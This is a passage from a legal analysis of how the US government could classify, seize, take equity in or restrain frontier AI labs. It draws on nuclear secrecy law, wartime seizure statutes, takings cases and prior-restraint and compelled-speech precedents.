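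Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, when industry wanted to build power reactors. The new Act let companies own reactors under license and narrowed the patent ban to inventions useful only in weapons. In 1964 Congress also allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel, which remains under federal control today. According to the code notes on CustomsMobile, Congress then dropped its finding that national security required the government to own all such material, but added that the change did not reduce the government's authority over it.

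### Secret without an order

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, calls the controls stricter than any Congress had imposed before or has imposed since. Information that fits the definition is "born classified," so no official has to classify it, and it makes no difference who produced it. The Atomic Energy Act does not forbid creating Restricted Data, but it does forbid passing it to people without authorization. Quist notes that a person without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then lose the right to possess it.

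Ordinary classification, unlike nuclear secrecy law, applies only to information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls, and only after an official decides to classify it. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets these rules for the Confidential, Secret and Top Secret system.

The order could cover some of a lab's work. If the Pentagon paid a lab to build a special version of a model, it could classify what the lab produced under that contract. It could also classify weights that the government had come to own. A president could remove the ownership limit by signing a new order, but that alone would achieve little, because only statutes bind an engineer who never signed a secrecy agreement. The main statute is the Espionage Act of 1917. Congress wrote a special rule for atomic information in 1946 partly because it thought that act was too weak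 to protect it.

The Energy Department, which now administers Restricted Data, has softened the rule in practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. The department then has to publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Officials may not classify anything to restrain competition or when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the regulation, doubted that the statute gives officials so much discretion.

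### KMS Fusion

In the late 1960s the physicist Keith Brueckner calculated that a powerful laser could crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it released fusion energy. Keeve Siegel, an entrepreneur in Ann Arbor, Michigan, agreed to pay for a laboratory, which became KMS Fusion. The idea resembled the hydrogen bomb, which also works by compressing fuel. Brueckner knew the bomb's design from consulting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953, and he had done his first calculations under a grant from the Atomic Energy Commission.

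In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission's security officials told Keith Brueckner that the work was classified and had to stop, as he recalled in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008). Brueckner and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually let the company go ahead. Brueckner said that the delay lasted only a few months and that the commission behaved reasonably, but Wellerstein noted that relations appeared less friendly in the letters he had read from the time. Brueckner's papers also suggested that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen with no past work on military lasers, though he did not remember that.

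The company therefore did its research under government secrecy rules while government laboratories worked on the same problem. In 1972 the commission declassified some of the main principles of laser fusion, and scientists at its Livermore laboratory published them in *Nature*. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he was upset because the article contained points that secrecy had kept out of his own papers. A private lab under an AI secrecy law could easily end up in the same position if the agency that controlled its publications also ran a competing project.

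KMS announced in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons with a laser, a few months before Livermore did, according to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024). But the pellets never ignited, and Brueckner admitted that his early estimate of the laser energy required had been too low by a factor of a thousand. The company relied on government contracts from 1975 and closed in 1993.

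No judge was involved in the Atomic Energy Commission's order to stop, or in its request in the 1960s that four companies abandon their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. All four complied. They had started with government permits to see classified information, so they had more to lose by refusing than an outsider would. *Scientific American* had no such permit to lose in 1950, but at the commission's request it still cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

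### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked him to remove the secret parts and sued when the magazine refused.

In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one sooner. The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing essentially the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

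Quist describes this as the only time the government has gone to court to enforce Restricted Data rules against a private party that would not comply. No appeals court ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's own deductions secret, so both sides can use the case. The government can argue that the only judge to face the question stopped publication within weeks, while a lab can respond that he did so for a hydrogen bomb, under a statute written for bombs, and that the secret got out anyway.

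### A laser process from Australia

In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. Cheap and compact enrichment could help a country build a bomb in secret. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data. In its notice, the department said only that the information was privately generated and concerned the SILEX process.

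The Department of Energy classified privately held information about enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech and the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act in more than twenty years. The newsletter later described the decision as unique, then corrected itself after the department's head of classification recalled at least one other case, which also involved laser enrichment.

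The government classified SILEX but let companies develop it, as long as they kept the classified parts among cleared people. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a joint venture of General Electric and Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over objections from the Federation of American Scientists and other arms control groups that the technology would make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread. If the government treated a training method the same way, the lab could keep using it, as it could under a secrecy order.

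### What the Act could reach inside an AI lab

The Atomic Energy Act covers data about nuclear weapons and materials, not an AI lab's training methods. The Department of Energy's rules also presume that mathematics and engineering are unclassified. The Institute for Law & AI puts the Act among the "somewhat less promising" existing powers over frontier models, well behind the Defense Production Act and export controls.

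If a chatbot derived an unpublished detail of a bomb's design, its answer would fit the definition of Restricted Data, which does not depend on who produced the information. The government could ask a court to stop the lab from giving users such answers. If the lab could not block them reliably, an injunction might in effect keep the model off the market.

Testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge is difficult because officials with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether nuclear information in the open literature is accurate. If they told uncleared engineers that a model's bomb design would work, they would reveal the secret. A lab that wanted to know how dangerous its model was would need cleared staff or have to leave the judgment to the government.

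The department's rules also define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. The government might argue that this covers a weights file that could be made to yield a working weapon design. If a court agreed, the lab could not let uncleared employees or an ordinary cloud company handle the file, and research on the model would largely stop until the clearances came through.

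The lab would answer that almost nothing in the file concerns weapons, that it could remove the dangerous knowledge by retraining the model or filter its answers, and that much of a model's output about bombs comes from published books. A judge would probably limit an order to the dangerous answers. Still, the government's argument gets stronger as models improve, because a system able to run AI research on its own might also derive weapons physics that no book contains. Even then, the Act would control who could handle the model but would not require the lab to give the government a copy.

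### An Atomic Energy Act for AI

Congress would need a new statute to control AI the way it controlled nuclear energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows which parts would be difficult to write.

The hardest part of writing a similar statute for AI would be defining the restricted information. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, so it restricted nearly everything. An AI statute covering all data on the training of advanced models would include university courses and thousands of published papers. A narrower statute, limited to unpublished methods or to models above some level of ability, would need an agency that could measure that ability and update the threshold.

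A statute that made a frontier lab's methods secret would also have to let its staff keep working. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required an FBI investigation before a contractor's employees could see restricted data, but people already cleared by the Manhattan Project could continue their work in the meantime. A frontier lab employs many foreign researchers, and most of its staff have never applied for a clearance. Without a similar exception, a law that took effect overnight would halt the lab, even if Congress did not intend that.

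A law transferring ownership would be easier to draft. One sentence of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred all fissionable material to the Atomic Energy Commission "by virtue of this Act," and a similar sentence could transfer the weights of every model above a threshold. The government would own the weights once the president signed the bill, but officials would still have to obtain the files and find people who could run them. To get the rest of what gives a lab its lead, they would need something like the 1946 Act's duty to report inventions, which applied whether or not anyone had sought a patent.

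No bill in Congress goes nearly that far. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, wording that The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for Congress, including nationalization. Neither has become law, and both provisions call for plans without granting the power to carry them out. Enacting such a provision might even weaken the legal case of a president who later seized a lab without further authority, because the lab's lawyers would argue that Congress had asked for options so that it could make the choice itself.

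### Classifying research that private people produce

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the fullest legal study of this question, argues that classifying research is sound policy but would probably face serious constitutional problems. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial AI research too, though perhaps less strongly. A ban on publishing such research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. To block a paper on training methods, the government would have to persuade a judge that publishing it poses such a threat.

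Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They rely partly on a 1990s encryption software case in which a federal appeals court treated human-readable source code as speech and distinguished it from the object code that machines run. The ruling has little force as precedent because the litigation ended before the Supreme Court considered it. If they are right, Congress could restrict the weights with less legal risk than the ideas behind them.

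The free speech problem may be smaller for the lab leading a takeoff than for everyone else, because that lab has strong reasons to keep its methods secret and might welcome a law that punished employees for leaking them. The law would conflict with free speech if a university researcher or rival lab independently discovered the same method and wanted to publish it. They would be in a position like Morland's, but the government would find it harder to demonstrate the danger of a result in mathematics or engineering than that of a bomb diagram.

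### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government required it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result, which suggests that withholding a few facts can delay a rival by years. Mark and Scher note that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there have been no widely publicized reports of any other group having one, though they concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this limited spread.

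A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which take large and conspicuous plants to make. Mark and Scher suggest that chips are the equivalent for AI, and training a frontier model does require a great many of them. But a finished model is a file, and a thief who copied it could run it with far fewer chips than the lab used to train it.

Secrecy can also slow work. Quist reports that the Manhattan Project's rule limiting people to the information their own jobs required caused a significant delay at least once. A government that wanted to slow a lab might not mind such delays, but they would concern one that wanted to preserve the lab's lead over China, especially if the same rule kept researchers from checking one another's safety work.

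The greatest difference between the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and a similar AI statute is who controls the technology when Congress acts. In 1946 the Army had the plants, the nuclear material and the bombs, and the Act mainly transferred them to a civilian agency and stopped private companies from building their own. An AI statute would have to take the technology from companies whose products hundreds of millions of people use every day, and those companies would lobby against it. Even without that opposition, Senator McMahon's bill took more than seven months to become law, and one lab could pull ahead in an AI takeoff within weeks.

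## Statutes that let the government take possession

An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act could take Congress months to write. A president who wanted to take over a lab sooner would have to rely on older laws that expressly let the government take possession of private facilities. Three might apply: section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, an industrial mobilization provision in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, and section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. All three are in force and, unlike the Defense Production Act, don't need periodic renewal. A president who met their conditions would have the congressional authorization that Truman lacked in the steel case. The lab would argue that Congress wrote these laws for factories, mines and telegraph lines.

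### Order, refusal, possession

Section 18 is part of the statute that governs the military draft. The president can use it without a war or a declared emergency, but cannot begin by seizing anything. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* sets out five steps.

1. Finding. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials." Congress must already have authorized the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or for the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Energy Department.
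2. Notice. If the order would cost more than $25 million, the president notifies the armed services committees and waits for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may disapprove.
3. Order. An agency places the order and tells the company that it comes under section 18. The company must put it ahead of other work and fill it on time.
4. Refusal or failure. The company does not give the order precedence, misses the deadline, or does not deliver the kind, quantity or quality ordered.
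5. Possession. The president may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" of that company, and any agency may run it to produce what the government requires.

Section 18 does not require officials to ask a judge first. Anyone who willfully fails to prioritize or fill an order placed under it, including a company's officers, commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders. The Code's note on that delegation does not mention possession, so the president would probably have to approve a takeover personally. No president appears to have taken a plant under section 18.

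The $25 million threshold largely determines how quickly the government can use the power. Long recesses do not count toward the 60 days, and the final adjournment of a Congress breaks the session, so officials who gave notice in December 2026 would have to start counting again in January. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one-house vetoes are unconstitutional, so one house probably can no longer block an order, but the notice and the wait would probably still apply.

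Officials could avoid the wait by keeping the order below $25 million. Section 18 does not require the seized facility to be proportionate to the order, so a lab that refused a $10 million order could in principle lose its main research site. But a low price would be hard to defend if the order was for the model weights, and harder the larger the lab's lead. The section entitles the company to fair compensation, and the best model of a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars is surely worth more than $25 million.

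A lab can prevent a takeover by filling the government's order. But if officials ordered the model weights, the lab would have to either hand them over or risk the government taking possession of the lab. Section 18 may therefore be the strongest threat in existing law for forcing a lab to hand over its weights, provided that weights count as "articles or materials."

### Weights as articles, labs as facilities

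An order for priority access to a model is the easiest kind to defend under the Defense Production Act but probably the hardest under section 18. A customer who sends questions to a model on the lab's servers is buying a service. Congress included services in the Defense Production Act, but section 18 does not mention them.

It is less clear whether section 18 covers the weights. Lawyers for the lab would cite *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law means material things, not digital files sent over the internet. The government could get around that ruling by ordering the weights on a physical drive. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that software in the abstract was not a "component" of an invention but that a copy on a disk could be. The lab would answer that the government wants the numbers, not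 the drive, and that Congress included technical information in the Defense Production Act's definition of "materials" but never added it to section 18. The question would probably be hard for a judge, but the government may have a slightly better argument because armies have bought software on disks for decades.

Congress must also have authorized the purchase "exclusively" for the armed forces. Officials could probably find a military AI program to cite, but a model they meant to share with civilian agencies or a national research project would not qualify.

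If weights are articles, a data center that trains models is presumably a facility that produces them. The lab could object that "other facility" after "plant" and "mine" means a similar industrial site. The closest ruling on that point came from the Army's seizure of Montgomery Ward's stores and warehouses in December 1944. The wartime statute covered any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to manufacture, produce or mine articles useful to the war effort. A trial judge in Chicago held that a retailer produced nothing, but the appeals court reversed two to one, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The ruling carries little weight as precedent because the Army then gave the property back and the Supreme Court had the case dismissed as moot.

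Section 18 also covers only a facility "of such person," meaning the company that refused. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon. Taking over Anthropic's offices would not give the government possession of Amazon's data centers, because Amazon would not have refused an order. The government might, however, claim whatever rights Anthropic had under its lease. Google owns its data centers, so a refusal by Google would expose far more to seizure.

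The law lets officials operate a facility for production but has no provision for closing one. If the government only wanted to halt a lab's work, it would have to take over the lab and assign its machines to other work, which a judge might well see as a pretext.

### When war is imminent

The second law is section 4882 of Title 10, *Industrial mobilization*, which was section 2538 until January 2022. Older commentary still uses the former number. "In time of war or when war is imminent," the president may, through the head of any department, order from any company "necessary products or materials" of a type that it usually makes or could make. The company must put the order first. If it refuses to prioritize the order, to fill it, or to sell at a price the department considers reasonable, the president may take immediate possession of its plant. The owner gets a fair rental. The penalty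 is up to three years in prison and a fine under the general criminal code of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for a company.

Section 4882 has no spending threshold or waiting period, and it does not require Congress to have authorized the particular purchase. In wartime it would be much faster than section 18 for a large order. Outside wartime, its use depends on whether war is "imminent," which the section does not define. An AI race is not itself a war, but a president might argue that a rival state would attack before an American lab's lead became decisive, and judges would hesitate to contradict him about a foreign government's intentions. Courts have read "time of war" more strictly in other laws. In 1970 the highest military court held that the fighting in Vietnam was not a "time of war" for the purpose of court-martialing civilians, because Congress had not declared war.

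An order may cover any necessary "products," which could include a model. But the government may seize only a "plant" that can manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces," or that its owner could readily convert for that purpose. A lab's executives might therefore commit a crime by refusing an order even if officials could not legally seize the lab's data center.

### Radio stations and wires

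Section 706 of the Communications Act is the only one of the three laws that expressly lets the government close a facility, and it does not require a company to refuse an order first. The U.S. Code still listed it in April 2026 as section 606 of Title 47, *War powers of President*.

The Communications Act gives the president power over radio in a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president may close a station, remove its equipment or let a government department use the station. In 1951 Congress extended this power to devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." The Institute for Law & AI observes that this definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI. A court would probably not accept that reading, because Congress was worried about enemy aircraft navigating by American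 transmitters, and aircraft don't navigate by data centers. The institute calls the power unused. That seems right for the 1951 addition, but President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after Pearl Harbor. Six months before that, a Justice Department memorandum (1941) had advised that a proclaimed national emergency would let him close any station.

The power over wires has a narrower trigger, a proclaimed "state or threat of war." Under the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, the president may then close, use or control "any facility or station for wire communication." The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner. A committee report in the Congressional Serial Set explained that Congress was adding it because the First World War power to take over wire systems had lapsed. Congress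 passed the amendment on January 26, 1942, and Roosevelt (1942) invoked the new power on March 6.

Customers reach an AI company's models by cable, and the Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services incidental to it. The government could argue that a server that sends a chatbot's replies is part of that equipment. Its case for ordering network companies to close the lines into a lab's data centers would be much stronger. That would cut off the public as thoroughly as the June export letter did, but engineers on site could keep training models. Willfully disobeying an order would carry up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or up to 20 years if the person intended to help a foreign nation.

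Courts have given the president wide discretion to decide when such a power is needed. President Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies in the summer of 1918 and kept them for a year. South Dakota argued that he had no good reason to do so. In *Dakota Central Telephone v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review that question, because Congress had given him the power and the state objected only to how he had used it. A lab would therefore do better to argue that it is not a wire facility than that no threat of war exists.

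### Who ran the seized businesses

In most wartime seizures, the government left most of the management to the companies. When Roosevelt seized the coal mines in May 1943 to end a strike, the Interior Department told mine managers to stay on as government agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" It returned the mines by October. One small company sued, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court held that the government had actually taken the mine, even though the company's managers had kept running it as before.

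Wilson held the railroads for 26 months, from the end of 1917 to March 1920, and merged their operations under a federal director. Roosevelt's Army held them for three weeks starting in December 1943, with several railroad presidents serving as temporary colonels. Truman's 1950 rail seizure lasted 21 months and was still in effect when the Supreme Court heard the steel case.

These arrangements worked because the owners cooperated, or at least did not mind much. Many mine operators and railroads were glad to have Washington deal with the unions. But Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, refused to obey the War Labor Board's order to extend a union contract, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office in his chair. The government returned that property after about two weeks. Avery still would not comply, so in December the Army seized Ward stores and warehouses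 in seven cities. The Army held only part of the company, and the head office kept working against it. The trial judge ruled the seizure unlawful but let the Army stay during the appeal, so Ward did not get the properties back until October 1945.

A hostile lab would be much harder to run than a department store, because the government would need the lab's staff as well as its servers. Section 18 does not oblige employees of a seized company to stay, and it leaves ordinary employment laws in place. Government possession does help against an organized strike. Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, and when the miners walked out that November, the Supreme Court upheld a contempt fine against their union, reasoning that the miners were in effect working for the government. That ruling would not help the government keep engineers who resigned individually.

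### The lapsed requisition power and condemnation

Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes Title II of the act, in force from 1950 to 1953, as letting the president requisition private property whose use he considered necessary for national defense. He first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. In 1951 Congress added a power to condemn real estate "together with any personal property located thereon or used therewith," and to take possession as soon as the government filed its petition. That wording would have covered both a data center's building and the machines inside it.

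Congress let the seizure power in Title II of the Defense Production Act expire in June 1953, as the Korean War was ending, and formally repealed the title in 2009. The House bill to renew the Act would not restore that power. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill would reuse the title number for the Act's provisions on loans and subsidies.

The government still has ordinary eminent domain, which can be quick. Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, ownership passes as soon as the government files a declaration in federal court and deposits its own estimate of the property's value. The judge decides when the occupants must leave, and a trial over the price can follow years later.

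The Army used a similar procedure on a working business in 1942, when it condemned the temporary use of the Kimball Laundry in Omaha. A court granted immediate possession. The Army kept most of the 180 employees and washed soldiers' clothes there for more than three years, during which the owners had no way to serve their customers. The Army relied on a wartime statute that has since expired.

Today's quick procedure covers only land and buildings. Officials who used it on a lab would own the premises and could evict the company, but the lab would still own the weights and could copy them elsewhere before it left. The 1931 Act also does not itself authorize a taking, so another statute has to permit the acquisition. A provision of Title 10 bars the military departments from acquiring real estate unless a law expressly authorizes it. Congress must also have provided the money. A president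 might find enough for one building in an existing construction account, but no account holds nearly enough to buy a frontier lab.

### Shares by agreement

Since 2025 the federal government has acquired stakes in companies by agreement with their owners, without using any of these laws. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026) counts stakes in 40 companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced a 15 percent stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. In August, 15 days after President Trump publicly told Intel's chief executive to resign, the government received 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Much of that money was grants Intel was already expecting under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in a rocket-motor business that L3Harris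 was spinning off.

Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, concludes that the Pentagon's purchases of company shares are probably unlawful. His best evidence is that the White House asked Congress for authority to take stakes, did not get it, and went ahead anyway. The Pentagon has pointed to Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases. Press replies that Title III has never mentioned shares, that spending above $50 million generally needs Congress's approval, and that Congress dealt with acquiring interests in property in Title II, which has lapsed. The Pentagon has also cited its Industrial Base Fund, but in December 2025 Congress listed the ways officials may spend that money, and buying shares is not among them.

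Others share these doubts. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that the legal basis "appears questionable" (Defense One, 2026). The law professors Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, call the administration's recent dealings with companies "occasionally illegal." The government has a written defense, a legal opinion that the White House helped the Pentagon prepare, according to Mueller (2026) in *‘This pushes the boundaries’*.

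Judges may seldom get to consider that defense, because a company that has taken the money has little reason to sue. Intel's shareholders have sued, though, arguing that the government had no right to demand equity in exchange for grants. Taylor-Kale (2026), the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for industrial base policy, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She notes that Congress has clearly authorized only a few bodies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, to hold equity. Press thinks that a rival bidder for Pentagon contracts could also sue, since the department now profits when its own supplier wins.

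In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was staying out, but by July OpenAI was in early talks about giving 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, to a public fund to which other labs would also contribute. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) noted that a deal on that scale would probably need an act of Congress.

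A 5 percent holding would not by itself give officials control of a lab, but the terms of a deal could. As a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in 2025, the government took a "golden share," a special share that gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in a lab could let the government veto releases, test unreleased models or require the lab to deposit a copy of the weights. None of the seizure statutes would give officials that much or let them write the terms themselves.

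The lab would have to agree, and companies can refuse. *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* (DeHaven, 2026) reports that Pure Lithium rejected Commerce Secretary Lutnick's demand for control. Refusing is harder for a company that needs a federal permit or is waiting for federal money, and a frontier lab may need both a permit and money. Lutnick, who signed the June export letter, could also send another one during the negotiations.

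## Compensation, free speech and the speed of the courts

Even if the government complied fully with an applicable statute, the lab could still sue under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A compensation claim would often succeed after a handover, but the lab would usually receive money years later rather than get its property back. The First Amendment limits what officials may forbid a company to publish or force it to express. A free speech claim can stop an order, but it protects fewer of a lab's activities.

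### What counts as a taking

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research on the safety of its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to judge rival companies' products and to publish some of it. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the owner's right to exclude others, so an agency that discloses the secret destroys the property even if the owner still has the data. The same reasoning would cover a lab's weights and training methods, so the government could not avoid paying by pointing out that the lab still had its own copy.

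Monsanto won only in part, though. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, and the Court held that breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto lost on the data it submitted after 1978, because it knew by then that the agency might use or disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides. The government could make the same argument against a lab that joined the voluntary 30-day review under President Trump's 2026 order, if the terms let officials keep or study the model. A lab that delivered its weights under threat of prosecution would have a much stronger claim.

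If the government took possession of a lab but left its managers in charge, the owners could rely on *Pewee Coal*, the 1951 mine case, to claim compensation. The coal company recovered only $2,241.26, the part of its losses that the courts attributed to wage increases during the government's five months in possession. In the 1949 *Kimball Laundry* case, the Court held that the Army had to pay for the lost value of the laundry's customer routes as well as rent for the plant. A lab would cite that case to claim for the customers and the research lead it lost during a takeover.

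A halt is much less likely to count as a taking. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their miners and equipment would go to more useful work, such as digging copper. The owners sued and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). The Court said that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and that war requires strict regulation of nearly all resources. Officials who stopped a lab from training without taking or using its weights or machines would rely on that case. If they gave the lab's machines to a Pentagon project, the lab could argue that the government was now using its property.

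### Money later

*Monsanto* also explains why a compensation claim rarely stops a taking. If a law authorizes the taking and the owner can sue for payment afterward, a court will not forbid it. The owner sues in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court in Washington.

The steel companies got their mills back because no law had authorized Truman's seizure. Justice Black noted that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials took unlawfully, which was one reason not to make the companies wait for damages. A lab's lawyers would therefore argue first that the order was illegal, because a court could then block it. Their fallback would be that the order was a lawful taking, which could only win the lab compensation. The stronger the statutory authority for the order, the more likely the lab is to receive only compensation.

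A lab could also refuse to deliver its weights and, if penalized, argue that the government was taking its property without paying. The Horne family made this argument after the Agriculture Department fined them for refusing to set aside part of their raisin crop for the government, as growers then had to. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay for personal property as well as land, and it relieved the family of the fine without making them hand over the raisins first and then sue for payment. But a lab's executives would be risking prison, and the Hornes litigated for more than a decade.

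The closest modern case to the takeover of a giant company is the rescue of the insurer AIG in September 2008. The Federal Reserve demanded 79.9 percent of the company in return for an $85 billion loan. Starr International, a major shareholder, sued in 2011. In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take the shares, but awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court held that Starr could not bring the claim, because the claim belonged to AIG.

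### What a lab is worth

Compensation is usually fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. A frontier lab's market value changes quickly. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and June 2026, and by June it was close to what the United States spends on defense in a year. A permanent fund pays court judgments against the United States without a new vote in Congress, but it was not designed for a judgment that large.

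The lab would argue that a company months from a decisive lead is worth more than its last funding round. The government would call that speculation, and could cite precedent for disregarding any part of the price that its own demand created. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a tugboat's owner was not owed the rise in value caused by the government's wartime need. Officials might add that the lab was worth less because they could lawfully have halted it anyway, an argument similar to the one that left Starr with nothing.

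A judge would find a copy of the weights even harder to price, because no lab has sold its best model outright and the lab's loss would depend on what the government later did with the copy. If the Pentagon ran it only on its own computers, it could argue that the lab had lost only one customer's fees. If a rival lab worked on the government project, the lost secret might be worth most of the company.

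### A ban on publishing

If the government ordered a lab not to publish its research, the lab would challenge the order as a prior restraint. The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), which concerned the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspaper began printing extracts on June 13, a judge stopped it on June 15, and on June 30 the Supreme Court let it continue by a vote of six to three. The Court held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

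The Pentagon Papers ruling is a weaker precedent when Congress has passed a law authorizing the government to block publication. Justices Potter Stewart, Byron White and Thurgood Marshall, whose votes the newspapers needed, all gave weight to the fact that no statute authorized the injunction. The judge who stopped *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen bomb article in 1979 had such a statute. A president who ordered a lab to keep quiet without statutory authority would probably lose in court, but one enforcing a narrow secrecy law on a demonstrably dangerous method would have a real chance of winning.

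Publishing code or weights raises a further difficulty, because a program does things as well as expressing ideas. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export license to publish his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the appeals court treated source code as speech and objected that officials had unlimited discretion, no deadline and no court reviewing their refusals. If Commerce's June letter to Anthropic covered speech, it had much the same defects. But the court agreed to rehear *Bernstein* and withdrew the opinion, and the case ended after the government loosened its rules.

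In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. This second approach fits model weights better, since people almost always download them to run the model.

### Forced retraining

An order to retrain a model raises the opposite problem, because the government would be making the lab produce something. The lab's best recent precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company engages in expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional.

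A lab shapes its model's answers at least as deliberately as a platform shapes a news feed. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, an approach its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has described as training the model to follow "a set of normative principles." Anthropic would see an order to train Claude on different principles as an order to rewrite the constitution.

Judges may not agree. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decisions to an AI system. A lab chooses the principles its model follows but not each answer, and no court has settled whether that counts as expression. The government would also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court unanimously let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters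 did not make a school endorse them, and added that Congress could have required access directly. A model on a classified network has only military users, who would not mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions.

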